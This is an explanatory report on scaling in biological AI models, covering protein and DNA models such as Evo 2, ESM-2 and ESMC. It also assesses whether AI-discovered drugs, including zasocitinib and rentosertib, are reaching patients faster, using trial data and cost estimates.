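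Neither method needs laboratory measurements. In *AI for Biologists*, Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) point out that there are hundreds of millions of unlabelled sequences, while reliable labels, such as whether a mutation causes disease, are scarce and take a lot of work to produce. Sequences alone carry information about function because organisms with a broken essential protein rarely leave descendants. An amino acid that hardly varies between species is therefore probably important.

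To predict the effect of a mutation, researchers compare two of the model's probabilities:

**score = ln(probability of the new amino acid ÷ probability of the original one).**

A score near zero suggests that a mutation is harmless, and a strongly negative score suggests that it is harmful. Researchers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on mutations whose effects a laboratory has measured.

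### What Evo 2 and ESM3 can do

Evo 2 can score mutations anywhere in a genome, including the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. A protein model can't do this because it reads only amino acids. Evo 2 can also write DNA sequences as long as the genome of a very simple bacterium, though only laboratory experiments can show whether such a genome would work in a cell.

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, handles a protein's sequence, structure and function together. A researcher can specify part of the structure and what the protein should do, and the model fills in the rest. EvolutionaryScale used it to design a fluorescent protein that differs from its closest known relative at about 42% of its positions. The first design that glowed was about 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins, and a second round starting from that design produced a bright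 one. The team needed laboratory tests to find both.

### Small runs and scarce data

Training the largest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Evo 2 took about twice as much. These are among the largest training runs in biology. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atanasov wrote that such runs grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the leading protein language models, including DNA models, has grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 6.0. For specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predict one particular property, the estimate is 2.2-fold a year since May 2022, with an interval of 1.1 to 7.4. These estimates come from only 18 language models and 17 specialised ones, counting the top four in each group at any given time. When Epoch AI used the top ten instead, specialised models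 grew faster, at 4.3-fold a year against 2.7-fold for language models. The data therefore can't show which group is growing faster. It is also uncertain whether growth has slowed, because the margin of error allows for a steady trend.

In February 2026 Epoch AI reported that the largest biology runs were about a hundredth the size of frontier AI runs. At the speed estimated earlier for Colossus 2, the largest known AI site, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take

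10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s) ≈ 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour.

Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit biological AI more than compute does. It offers this as an observation and didn't test it, but some arithmetic supports it for proteins. Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *HyPLM Technical Report*, describe how they gathered 2.6 billion different protein sequences from public databases for the Chinese company Tencent. These contain 659 billion amino acids, less than a twentieth of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1. To use 10²⁴ FLOP in one pass through them, a model would need

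10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 659 × 10⁹) ≈ 250 billion parameters,

about two and a half times as many as the largest protein models have. Using as much compute as GPT-6 Astra would take 240 trillion parameters.

A developer can instead reuse the same data, but each repeat helps less. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained over 300 models on up to 200 billion tokens. When they repeated sequences from UniRef, a standard protein database, the models that predict the next amino acid improved less and less, and those that fill in gaps began to overfit, getting better on the training examples but worse on new ones. Adding sequences from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater, reduced both problems.

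Models of whole cells face a different shortage, because they need measurements of cells in many conditions. Biohub is spending $500 million on better simulations of human biology, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026). Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, told Axios that more data is the key and that a model's predictions become exponentially more useful as the data grow. That would be far better than the diminishing returns researchers have measured for proteins and text.

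### Why lower loss can mean worse predictions

A model can get better at predicting protein sequences and worse at predicting what mutations do. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, studied this with six ESM-2 models, which range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. They compared the models' scores with results from 154 laboratory experiments, each of which measured how well many mutated versions of a protein worked. They measured agreement by the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the experiment and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

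Larger models gave the original sequences higher probabilities, as their lower loss would suggest. But the model with 650 million parameters predicted the mutations better than the models with 3 billion and 15 billion.

The scoring formula helps explain why. Suppose a protein works about equally well with either of two similar amino acids at some position. A moderately confident model might give the original a probability of 0.30, the similar one 0.20, and a very different one 0.001. The similar one scores −0.4 and the different one −5.7, which is a useful distinction. An overconfident model might give them 0.98, 0.002 and 0.001, so both changes look very harmful, with scores of −6.2 and −6.9. A model that is too small gives all the amino acids similar probabilities, so every score is close to zero.

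About 20% of mutations in PTEN, a protein that helps prevent tumours, are harmful. Predictions from the ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with the results of an experiment on PTEN and cell growth, while the smallest and largest models were both below 0.3. Across the 154 experiments, ESM-2 models of every size did best on proteins for which they gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3.

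A model's confidence also depends on factors unrelated to how well a protein works. Hou and colleagues compared five models with the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. For one protein, one model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of 33%, while another gave them 10%.

Much smaller models avoid this problem by learning only from one protein's relatives. One of them, EVE, was also better at finding the important positions. At the 10% of positions where EVE was most confident, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful, compared with 9.0 for the largest ESM-2 model.

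These results apply to models not trained on measured mutations. Fine-tuned models don't have to use this formula, and Hou and colleagues note that larger models tend to do better after fine-tuning.

### More sequences and more compute

*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested the effect of data alone. It compared the scores of 14 models with the results of 213 mutation experiments. The models had the same size and design, but each was trained on a different yearly version of UniRef, from 2011 to 2024. The correlation rose unevenly and never exceeded 0.38. It fell between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained a billion sequences.

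Spinner and colleagues concluded that the models had not reached saturation, the point at which more data no longer helps. For beta-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial protein, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6. New database entries increasingly resemble old ones, so the number of sequences overstates how much new information the models received. Each year also had only one training run, so some of the ups and downs may be due to chance.

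Laboratory measurements helped much more. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 10% of the measured mutations in each experiment, its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.52 with the measured values. With 80%, the correlation was about 0.675. These figures are inflated because different mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and the test data. When the team kept each position in only one of the two sets, more measurements still improved the predictions, while extra years of unlabelled sequences made no consistent difference.

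More compute hasn't clearly helped with mutations either. HyPLM-Flash, the Tencent model, has 650 million parameters and took 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. On 217 mutation experiments its correlation was 0.409, statistically tied with three larger models trained with 6 to 83 times as much compute. All three had lower loss on unfamiliar proteins from UniRef. The models also differ in design and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compute, but it again shows that loss is a poor predictor of performance on this task.

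The November 2026 review by Cai and colleagues finds the same lack of consistent improvement across the literature. In several studies of models that predict how a cell responds when researchers switch off a gene, simple linear models or even predicting the average response worked as well as large models or better. Some of this was due to poor measures of success, and with better ones, several large models beat the simple methods. Cai's team thinks biological models may gain more from new kinds of data, and from designs suited to them, than from scale alone. For example, one model in the review improved its predictions of harmful variants by comparing the genomes of 100 vertebrates.

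### Where scale has helped

The best evidence for scaling comes from protein structure. Biohub trained ESMC models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters on the same 2.8 billion sequences. It then applied simple statistics to each model's internal calculations to predict which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein. The share of correct predictions rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute, and Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports no diminishing returns up to the largest model. Yoo's slides on this work, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, attribute ESM-2's earlier plateau to its smaller training set, about a fiftieth of the size.

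Biohub also built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of the largest ESMC model. It beat AlphaFold 3 on some tests without looking up related sequences from other species. Latent Space's *ESM* presents this as an example of Sutton's bitter lesson in biology, but adds that the training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, which does use related sequences. ESMFold2 therefore benefited indirectly from that specialised method.

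Lin and colleagues report that HyPLM-Flash found distant contacts more accurately than the largest ESMC model, with about an eightieth of the compute. The final stage of HyPLM-Flash's training included 1.6 million protein structures, while ESMC learned from sequences alone, so the structural data may have substituted for a great deal of compute.

Predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, or antigen, is a harder test because antibodies change so quickly that related sequences give few clues. OpenDDE, an open model from Aureka AI Research, predicted an acceptable structure for 66.4% of the pairs in a set of 164 recent structures, compared with 51.0% for ESMFold2. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) plots the performance of OpenDDE and several rivals against their training scale and finds that it rises smoothly but gradually flattens.

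The curve is weak evidence that compute caused the improvement, because the models come from different teams and differ in data and design. It also estimates training compute as tokens multiplied by parameters, which is a poor measure for these models. For example, OpenDDE's main module has about three times as many parameters as AlphaFold 3's but needs about nine times as much computation.

A second test in the paper changed only the compute used to make predictions. As OpenDDE generated more candidate structures for each pair, the share of pairs with at least one good candidate rose from about 66% to over 90% on one benchmark. But the model couldn't reliably pick the best candidate. When it selected one, the share of highly accurate predictions rose only from 28% to 34%.

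In *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation*, Pourmirzaei, Esmaili and colleagues (2026) measured how loss falls as protein sequence models grow, with the data and number of training tokens fixed. For models that predict ordinary amino acids, their fit implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 4.5%. For models that predict tokens from a learned alphabet of 4,096 symbols, each describing an amino acid in its context, the reduction is 8.4%, closer to the 11% that Kaplan and colleagues found for text.

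The learned alphabet came from an ESM-2 model, whose training compute isn't included. The steeper fall in loss also didn't lead to better results on every test. The learned alphabet cut the share of very repetitive sequences from 43% to 20%. But in a separate test that excluded such sequences, a structure predictor was more confident about the proteins from the amino-acid model.

**Protein design.** The ProGen3 models generate protein sequences and have up to 46 billion parameters. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) made some of these proteins in a laboratory and found that larger models produced viable ones from many more protein families. Larger models also improved more with further training on laboratory data. Without that training, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models predict the effects of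 mutations better than the 10-billion and 46-billion-parameter models. Larger models may therefore learn useful information about function that the simple scoring formula used without further training doesn't capture.

### Separating data from compute

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measured different things and few of them varied data and compute separately.

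| Models | Task | Measure | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, six sizes | Effects of mutations | Correlation with experiments | Size and compute, with the same data |
| Yearly UniRef models | Effects of mutations | Correlation with experiments | Data, with the same size and design |
| HyPLM-Flash and larger models | Effects of mutations | Correlation with experiments | Data, compute and design together |
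| Models in the November 2026 review | Many | Many | Differs by study |
| ESMC | Contacts in folded proteins | Share of correct predictions | Size and compute, with the same data |
| OpenDDE and rivals | Antibody–antigen structures | Share of acceptable structures | Data, compute and design together |
| Amino-acid and learned-alphabet models | Predicting the next token | Loss | Size and compute, with the same data |
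| Cheng's 300 models | Predicting amino acids | Loss | Size and number of tokens separately |

Cheng's team varied both inputs, but fitted its scaling laws to loss, which is a poor guide to mutation effects. *Investigation of Scaling Laws for Encoder-Decoder Protein Language Models* also varies both inputs across more than 90 models of a different design.

Structure prediction may improve more with scale than the prediction of mutation effects because a protein's structure leaves similar patterns in the sequences of all its relatives. A model that finds more of these patterns can identify more contacts between amino acids. The effect of a mutation also depends on what the laboratory measured. A mutation might make a protein more stable but less active, and a model cannot learn which of these an experimenter cares about from natural sequences, however many it is trained on.

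### Are general AI models more useful?

Biologists may get more from the large language models behind chatbots and agents, which companies train with hundreds of times the compute used for Evo 2. But language models and biological models mostly do different jobs. To predict the structure of an unfamiliar protein, for example, an agent still has to run AlphaFold or a similar model.

BioReason combines a language model with Evo 2, a DNA model. Cai and colleagues report that the language model alone was 90% accurate at naming the disease a variant causes when it had a written description of the gene and its role, but only 49% accurate at judging from the DNA whether a variant was harmful. Adding Evo 2 raised the second figure to 80%. However, in a later test BioReason was just as accurate when researchers shuffled its biological inputs, so at least part of the improvement may have come from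 shortcuts in the data rather than from what Evo 2 had learned about DNA.

An agent can also give a correct answer that doesn't come from the evidence it cites. In another of the review's examples, an agent correctly named SORT1 as the gene through which a DNA variant affects cholesterol, and cited a score from AlphaGenome, a DNA model. But AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. The agent may have relied on published studies of SORT1, which wouldn't help with a gene that nobody had studied.

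General AI can also help biologists by improving specialised models. Tencent's research agent, Hyra 2.0, trained HyPLM-Flash, which matched much larger models in predictions about mutations. General models probably already matter more than specialised ones for everyday work such as coding and reading papers, but the evidence still favours specialised models for predictions about new sequences.

### An experiment that would settle it

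One experiment could test both scaling and the value of general models. Laboratories would choose about a hundred proteins with few close relatives in the databases and measure thousands of mutations in each. They would keep most of the results secret until every model had made its predictions.

Researchers would train one model design with 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, each on a tenth, a third and all of the available sequences. They would do each run from three random starting points, because chance alone can change a model's confidence a lot. The 36 runs would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, or a little over two days on Colossus 2. Each model would make predictions before and after fine-tuning on a small share of the measurements.

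If predictions improved with compute at every dataset size, biologists would have good reason to train much larger models. If extra compute helped only with the full set of sequences, they would need more sequences as well. If neither compute nor sequences mattered much until fine-tuning, laboratory measurements would be the bottleneck.

To compare general and specialised AI, the researchers would give an agent the same questions on its own, with the best specialised model, and with shuffled results from that model. They would also test the specialised model by itself. Only a better performance with the real results than with the shuffled ones would show that the specialised model had helped the agent. Measuring the mutations would take far longer than training the models.

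## Does faster computation bring faster medicines?

A prediction about a protein leads to a treatment only after a company has found a molecule that acts on the protein, shown that the molecule is safe and tested it in patients. Computers have already sped up the search for such molecules, but it is less clear whether patients get new drugs any sooner.

### From target to approval

A project usually begins with a target, a protein that seems to matter in a disease. Chemists look for a "hit", a molecule that affects the target, and improve it until it is strong, stable and apparently harmless. The drug then goes through safety tests in animals and three phases of human trials. *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a page that AIAIAI.FYI last checked in November 2026, gives the usual trial sizes. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred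 patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000.

The times, costs and pass rates in the table come from a well-known benchmark that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010.

| Stage | Time | Cost of one attempt | Share that pass | What computation can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1 year | $1 million | 80% | Search genetic data, screen molecules |
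| Hit to promising molecule | 1.5 years | $2.5 million | 75% | Suggest changes to the molecule |
| Final chemical improvements | 2 years | $10 million | 85% | Predict absorption and side effects |
| Animal tests | 1 year | $5 million | 69% | Predict some kinds of toxicity |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | $15 million | 54% | Supply safer molecules |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | $40 million | 34% | Help choose targets and patients |
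| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | $150 million | 70% | Help find patients and hospitals |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% | Help prepare documents |

The stages add up to 13.5 years. Only about 4% of projects pass all of them, so a company must start about 24 for each approved drug, at a total cost of about $870 million. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) repeats the often quoted figure of $2.6 billion, which comes from a later study and includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere.

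AI might help by speeding up the work before human trials or by raising the share of drugs that pass them. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen, which found that AI is cutting the time and cost of that early work by as much as 70%. If every project achieved that, the figures above imply that development would take 9.7 years instead of 13.5, and an approved drug would cost about 23% less. Raising the phase 2 pass rate from 34% to 50% would cut the cost by almost the same amount, because companies would pay for fewer failures. It would also give patients nearly 50% more drugs from the same number of trials, though each would take as long to develop as before.

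Trials now take longer than the benchmark. Clinical development took a median of 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IQVIA cited in Applied Clinical Trials (2026). These figures don't show that AI has failed to help, because a drug that finished a ten-year programme in 2025 entered its first trial around 2015, before most companies used modern AI.

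### Time saved before human trials

Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, is the best-documented case of a fast start to drug development. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing the molecule, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In *AI Meets IPF*, the company says it takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry.

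That is a saving of about one and a half to three years, but its size depends on the usual time used for comparison. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives the usual time as 4 to 5 years. An average over chosen molecules also leaves out projects that never produced one. Companies decide which projects to publicise, so the fastest are probably over-represented.

Faster early research has often failed to produce a medicine. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder from the British company Exscientia and a Japanese partner, took less than 12 months of exploratory research instead of about 4.5 years. In January 2020 it became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but the developers had abandoned it by early 2022, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

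Access to excellent predictions hasn't guaranteed quick progress to clinical trials either. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, was founded in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold's technology. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected clinical trials to begin by the end of 2025 but later moved the date to the end of 2026. As of July 2026, the company had not publicly named a drug candidate.

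### Success rates in trials

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of drug candidates from companies built around AI. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 such companies and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 with phase 1 results had succeeded (88%), as had 4 of the 10 with phase 2 results (40%). The industry average is 40–65% in phase 1 and 29% in phase 2, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

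| | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | 29% |

The phase 1 result looks better than chance alone would explain. The phase 2 result is inconclusive, because four or more successes in ten would happen about a third of the time even if the true success rate were 29%.

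Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a more careful comparison. IQVIA checked which small drug companies' projects had really used AI and compared them with projects at similar companies that had not. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI projects passed phase 1, well above the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few projects had finished phase 3 to compare. Roland warns that the AI group is fairly small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

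Evidence from later-stage trials is still limited. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis Haque and Sai-Palm presented to American cancer specialists in 2026, counted 117 treatments from 63 companies, according to IntuitionLabs. Sixty had completed phase 1, but only eight had completed phase 2. The 2024 count had ten completing phase 2, so the totals clearly depend a great deal on definitions.

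### Could easy targets explain the results?

Phase 1 trials mostly test the molecule, while phase 2 trials test whether acting on its target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but has not yet reduced the risk that the biological idea behind a drug is wrong.

Even the advantage in phase 1 may be partly due to the choice of projects. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues object that most AI projects use familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If another company has already shown that blocking a protein is safe in people, a new molecule that blocks it is less likely to prove unsafe. Roland also finds that most AI projects design molecules for known targets and far fewer look for new targets.

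*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies call a drug "AI-discovered" whether AI did one step or nearly all of them, and that many of the results in the 2024 count came from the companies themselves. A small company with only one or two drugs also has strong reasons to call phase 1 a success and continue development.

Defenders can answer some of these objections. If AI had merely helped weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2, but IQVIA found no drop in the phase 2 success rate. Getting more drugs through phase 1 is also valuable if the later success rates hold. Dimensions' *AI discovered drugs and the future of pharma R&D* quotes a calculation by Jayatunga's team that the share of drugs surviving all three phases would rise from 5–10% to about 9–18%. That estimate assumes that the 4 successes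 in 10 reflect the true success rate. With the Lilly benchmark, raising only the phase 1 rate from 54% to IQVIA's 75% would yield 1.4 times as many approved drugs and cut the cost of each by about 13%.

A new molecule for a familiar target can also be much better for patients than the old one, as a recent psoriasis drug shows.

### The most advanced candidates

Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. The American company Nimbus discovered it, and the Japanese company Takeda now owns it. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. In two phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo.

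Takeda also tested zasocitinib against deucravacitinib, an older drug that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). No drug generally described as AI-discovered had won full FDA approval by mid-November 2026.

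Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and its head of research rejects the label of first approved AI drug, as AIAIAI.FYI notes. The drug is good evidence that computation can improve a molecule, but weaker evidence about modern AI and none about finding new targets. Getting from the compound to a decision will also have taken about seven years.

The other two drugs furthest along are in phase 3.

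| Drug | Disease | Role of computation | Stage | Next main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Simulation and machine learning chose the molecule | FDA review | March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | AI improved an antibody for a known target | Phase 3 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Lung scarring | AI proposed the target and the molecule | Phase 3 | October 2029 |

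GB-0895 is an antibody from the American company Generate:Biomedicines, which aims to give it as one injection every six months. An earlier antibody against the same target is already in use, so the main gain may be convenience.

Several other AI drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did not relieve itching or inflammation in a trial of 91 adults. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, missed its main effectiveness goal in an early trial. Recursion's REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, showed promise in phase 2, where lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. But the company dropped it in May 2025, which *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes partly to limited effectiveness.

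### Rentosertib's phase 2a trial

REC-994 is a reason for caution about the early results for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease gradually scars and stiffens the lungs, and untreated patients typically lose around 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year. Insilico's AI identified the protein TNIK as a target and then generated a molecule to block it.

The 12-week trial randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who got which treatment. Seventeen people took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The researchers mainly tested safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

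AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference of about 119 ml would matter a lot to patients if it lasted. But combining the two margins of error gives a rough range of −11 to 249 ml for that difference, so the trial can't rule out that the drug had no effect.

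Seven of the 18 patients in the 60 mg group had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The other two groups had two and four patients with such events. The numbers are too small to show that the drug caused the extra cases, though liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

The trial was too small to measure the benefit well. Patients' results had a standard deviation of roughly 180 ml, so a true benefit of 119 ml would be about 0.66 standard deviations (d). Detecting it reliably would take about 37 patients in each group (by the rule 16 ÷ d²), twice as many as the trial had.

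Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 people at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese news report. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. If half the patients get the drug, the trial should reliably detect a benefit of about 0.32 standard deviations, half the size of the apparent effect in phase 2a. Fifteen months passed between publication of the phase 2a results and the first phase 3 dose, almost as long as Insilico took to find the target and design the drug.

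### Laboratories run by AI and robots

Some researchers hope to speed up the experiments themselves. In an automated laboratory, an AI system proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI uses the results to plan the next ones. The idea is older than today's language models. In 2009, a team led by Ross King reported that a robot called Adam had formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes.

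OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, reported one of the clearest measured results in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots to find a cheaper way to make a protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients and cut the cost by 40%, from the previous best of $698 a gram to $422.

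This is a real experimental gain, and few human teams could have tried so many mixtures by hand. But the task suited the method unusually well because the reactions take hours, a machine can measure the yield from the protein's glow, and nobody has to wait for an animal to fall ill or recover. The 40% reduction was in cost, so it doesn't show how much sooner a drug project would finish. People still prepared ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines.

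In drug development, such laboratories could probably help most with the two stages of improving a molecule, which together take 3.5 years in the Lilly benchmark. Making both stages five times as fast would cut the total from 13.5 years to 10.7. Robots can run more experiments at once and work through the night, but they can't shorten tests of fixed length, such as a six-month toxicity test in rats.

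### Where the years go in a trial

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial would take at least a year even if all 320 patients could start on the same day, because each takes part for 12 months. Its registry entry lists October 2029 as the date for the main results, 37 months after the first dose. Enrolment presumably accounts for most of the other 25 months, which works out at about 13 new patients a month, or one every three or four months at each centre.

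The asthma trials of GB-0895 began around the start of 2026. Each needs 786 people, and enrolment should finish in the first half of 2028.

The follow-up is harder to shorten. A company could measure lung capacity after 12 weeks instead of 52, but early signs can mislead, as they did with REC-994. Finding side effects also takes time and many patients. Zasocitinib works so well that about a dozen patients per group would have been enough to show that it beats a placebo. Its two main trials had 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya, *Q&A*, 2026), partly because they also compared it with another drug and partly because regulators need to know about rarer harms.

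Companies also lose time between trials, while they analyse results, raise money and negotiate with regulators. The IQVIA Institute found that these gaps took 17 months of a typical programme in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. The gaps grew again in 2025. Trials themselves also got longer, and Roland names slow enrolment as an important reason.

### Proposals to shorten trials

Enrolment and gaps between trials take up so much time that the system could be faster even if the biology stays slow. The proposals for speeding it up differ in how much they depend on computation.

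| Proposal | Time it could save | Needs mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Search health records for suitable patients | Enrolment | Computation and access to records |
| Predict how patients would fare untreated | Enrolment, through smaller control groups | Data, computation and regulators' consent |
| Run phases 2 and 3 as one continuous trial | Gaps between trials | Regulation and early funding |
| Accept an earlier sign of benefit | Follow-up | Long-term patient data and regulation |
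| Approve trials faster | Set-up | Regulation |

BiopharmaTrend's *Companies applying AI to de-risk clinical trials* describes companies that use AI to design trials, assemble evidence about untreated patients and manage trials while they run. Evidence about untreated patients can make a trial smaller. If a model's forecast of how each patient would do without the drug has a correlation ρ with the actual result, adjusting for the forecast reduces the number of patients needed by a fraction ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 320 patients needs 240. At rentosertib's expected rate of enrolment, that would save about six months. The calculation takes very little compute, but it needs good records of earlier patients, which are scarce. A smaller trial also reveals less about side effects.

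Companies have been slow to adopt such tools. IntuitionLabs' *How Many Clinical Trials Use AI?* reports a survey of 302 people in the industry, in which respondents had fully implemented AI in an average of 10.7% of 36 trial activities and had not started in 36.9%. Companies could therefore probably save time by making more use of existing AI software.

Changes in regulation can measurably shorten the time needed to start trials. Set-up times for clinical trials in Britain fell 35% after reforms to its system for approving research, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical trial setup times fall sharply in UK* (2026). The FDA has designed a pilot scheme to let human trials begin sooner, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA unveils framework for its expedited IND pilot* (2026). The agency normally has 30 days to object to a company's first human trial, so the scheme could save a lot of time only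 by requiring less work before companies apply. The American government is also trying to reduce animal testing, which would give companies more reason to predict toxicity by computer.

Accepting an earlier sign of benefit could save the most time for slow diseases, and AI may well help find such signs. But researchers have to show that drugs which improve the sign also improve patients' health, which takes results from several completed trials. Running phases 2 and 3 together needs almost no extra computation, but a company has to commit money to the larger trial before it has the results that normally persuade investors to pay for it.

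### Results to watch for

No single approval would show that computation has sped up medicine as a whole. The most informative results will arrive over about ten years.

| Outcome | What it would be evidence for | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves zasocitinib | Computation can produce a better drug for a known target | March 2027 |
| Rentosertib slows lung decline for a year | AI can find a new target that matters in patients | October 2029 or soon after |
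| AI drugs pass phase 2 clearly more often than others | AI improves the odds that a drug works | Early 2030s |
| The median clinical programme takes well under 10 years | Companies and regulators have made trials faster | 2030s, with earlier signs in enrolment times |
| Approvals per dollar rise across the industry | The gains extend beyond a few AI companies | Mid-2030s |

Distinguishing a true phase 2 success rate of 40% from one of 29% takes about 140 completed programmes, many times the number available so far. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026, so there may be enough results by the early 2030s if most of them complete phase 2. Researchers would also need to compare drugs for equally difficult targets, because a high success rate could again reflect the choice of easier ones.

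Development times will respond even more slowly. At the 2025 median of 10 years, a drug that entered its first trial in 2026 would finish development around 2036. Enrolment times and the gaps between trials can change within a year or two, so tracking them would make it possible to tell much earlier whether the slowest part of the process had begun to speed up.
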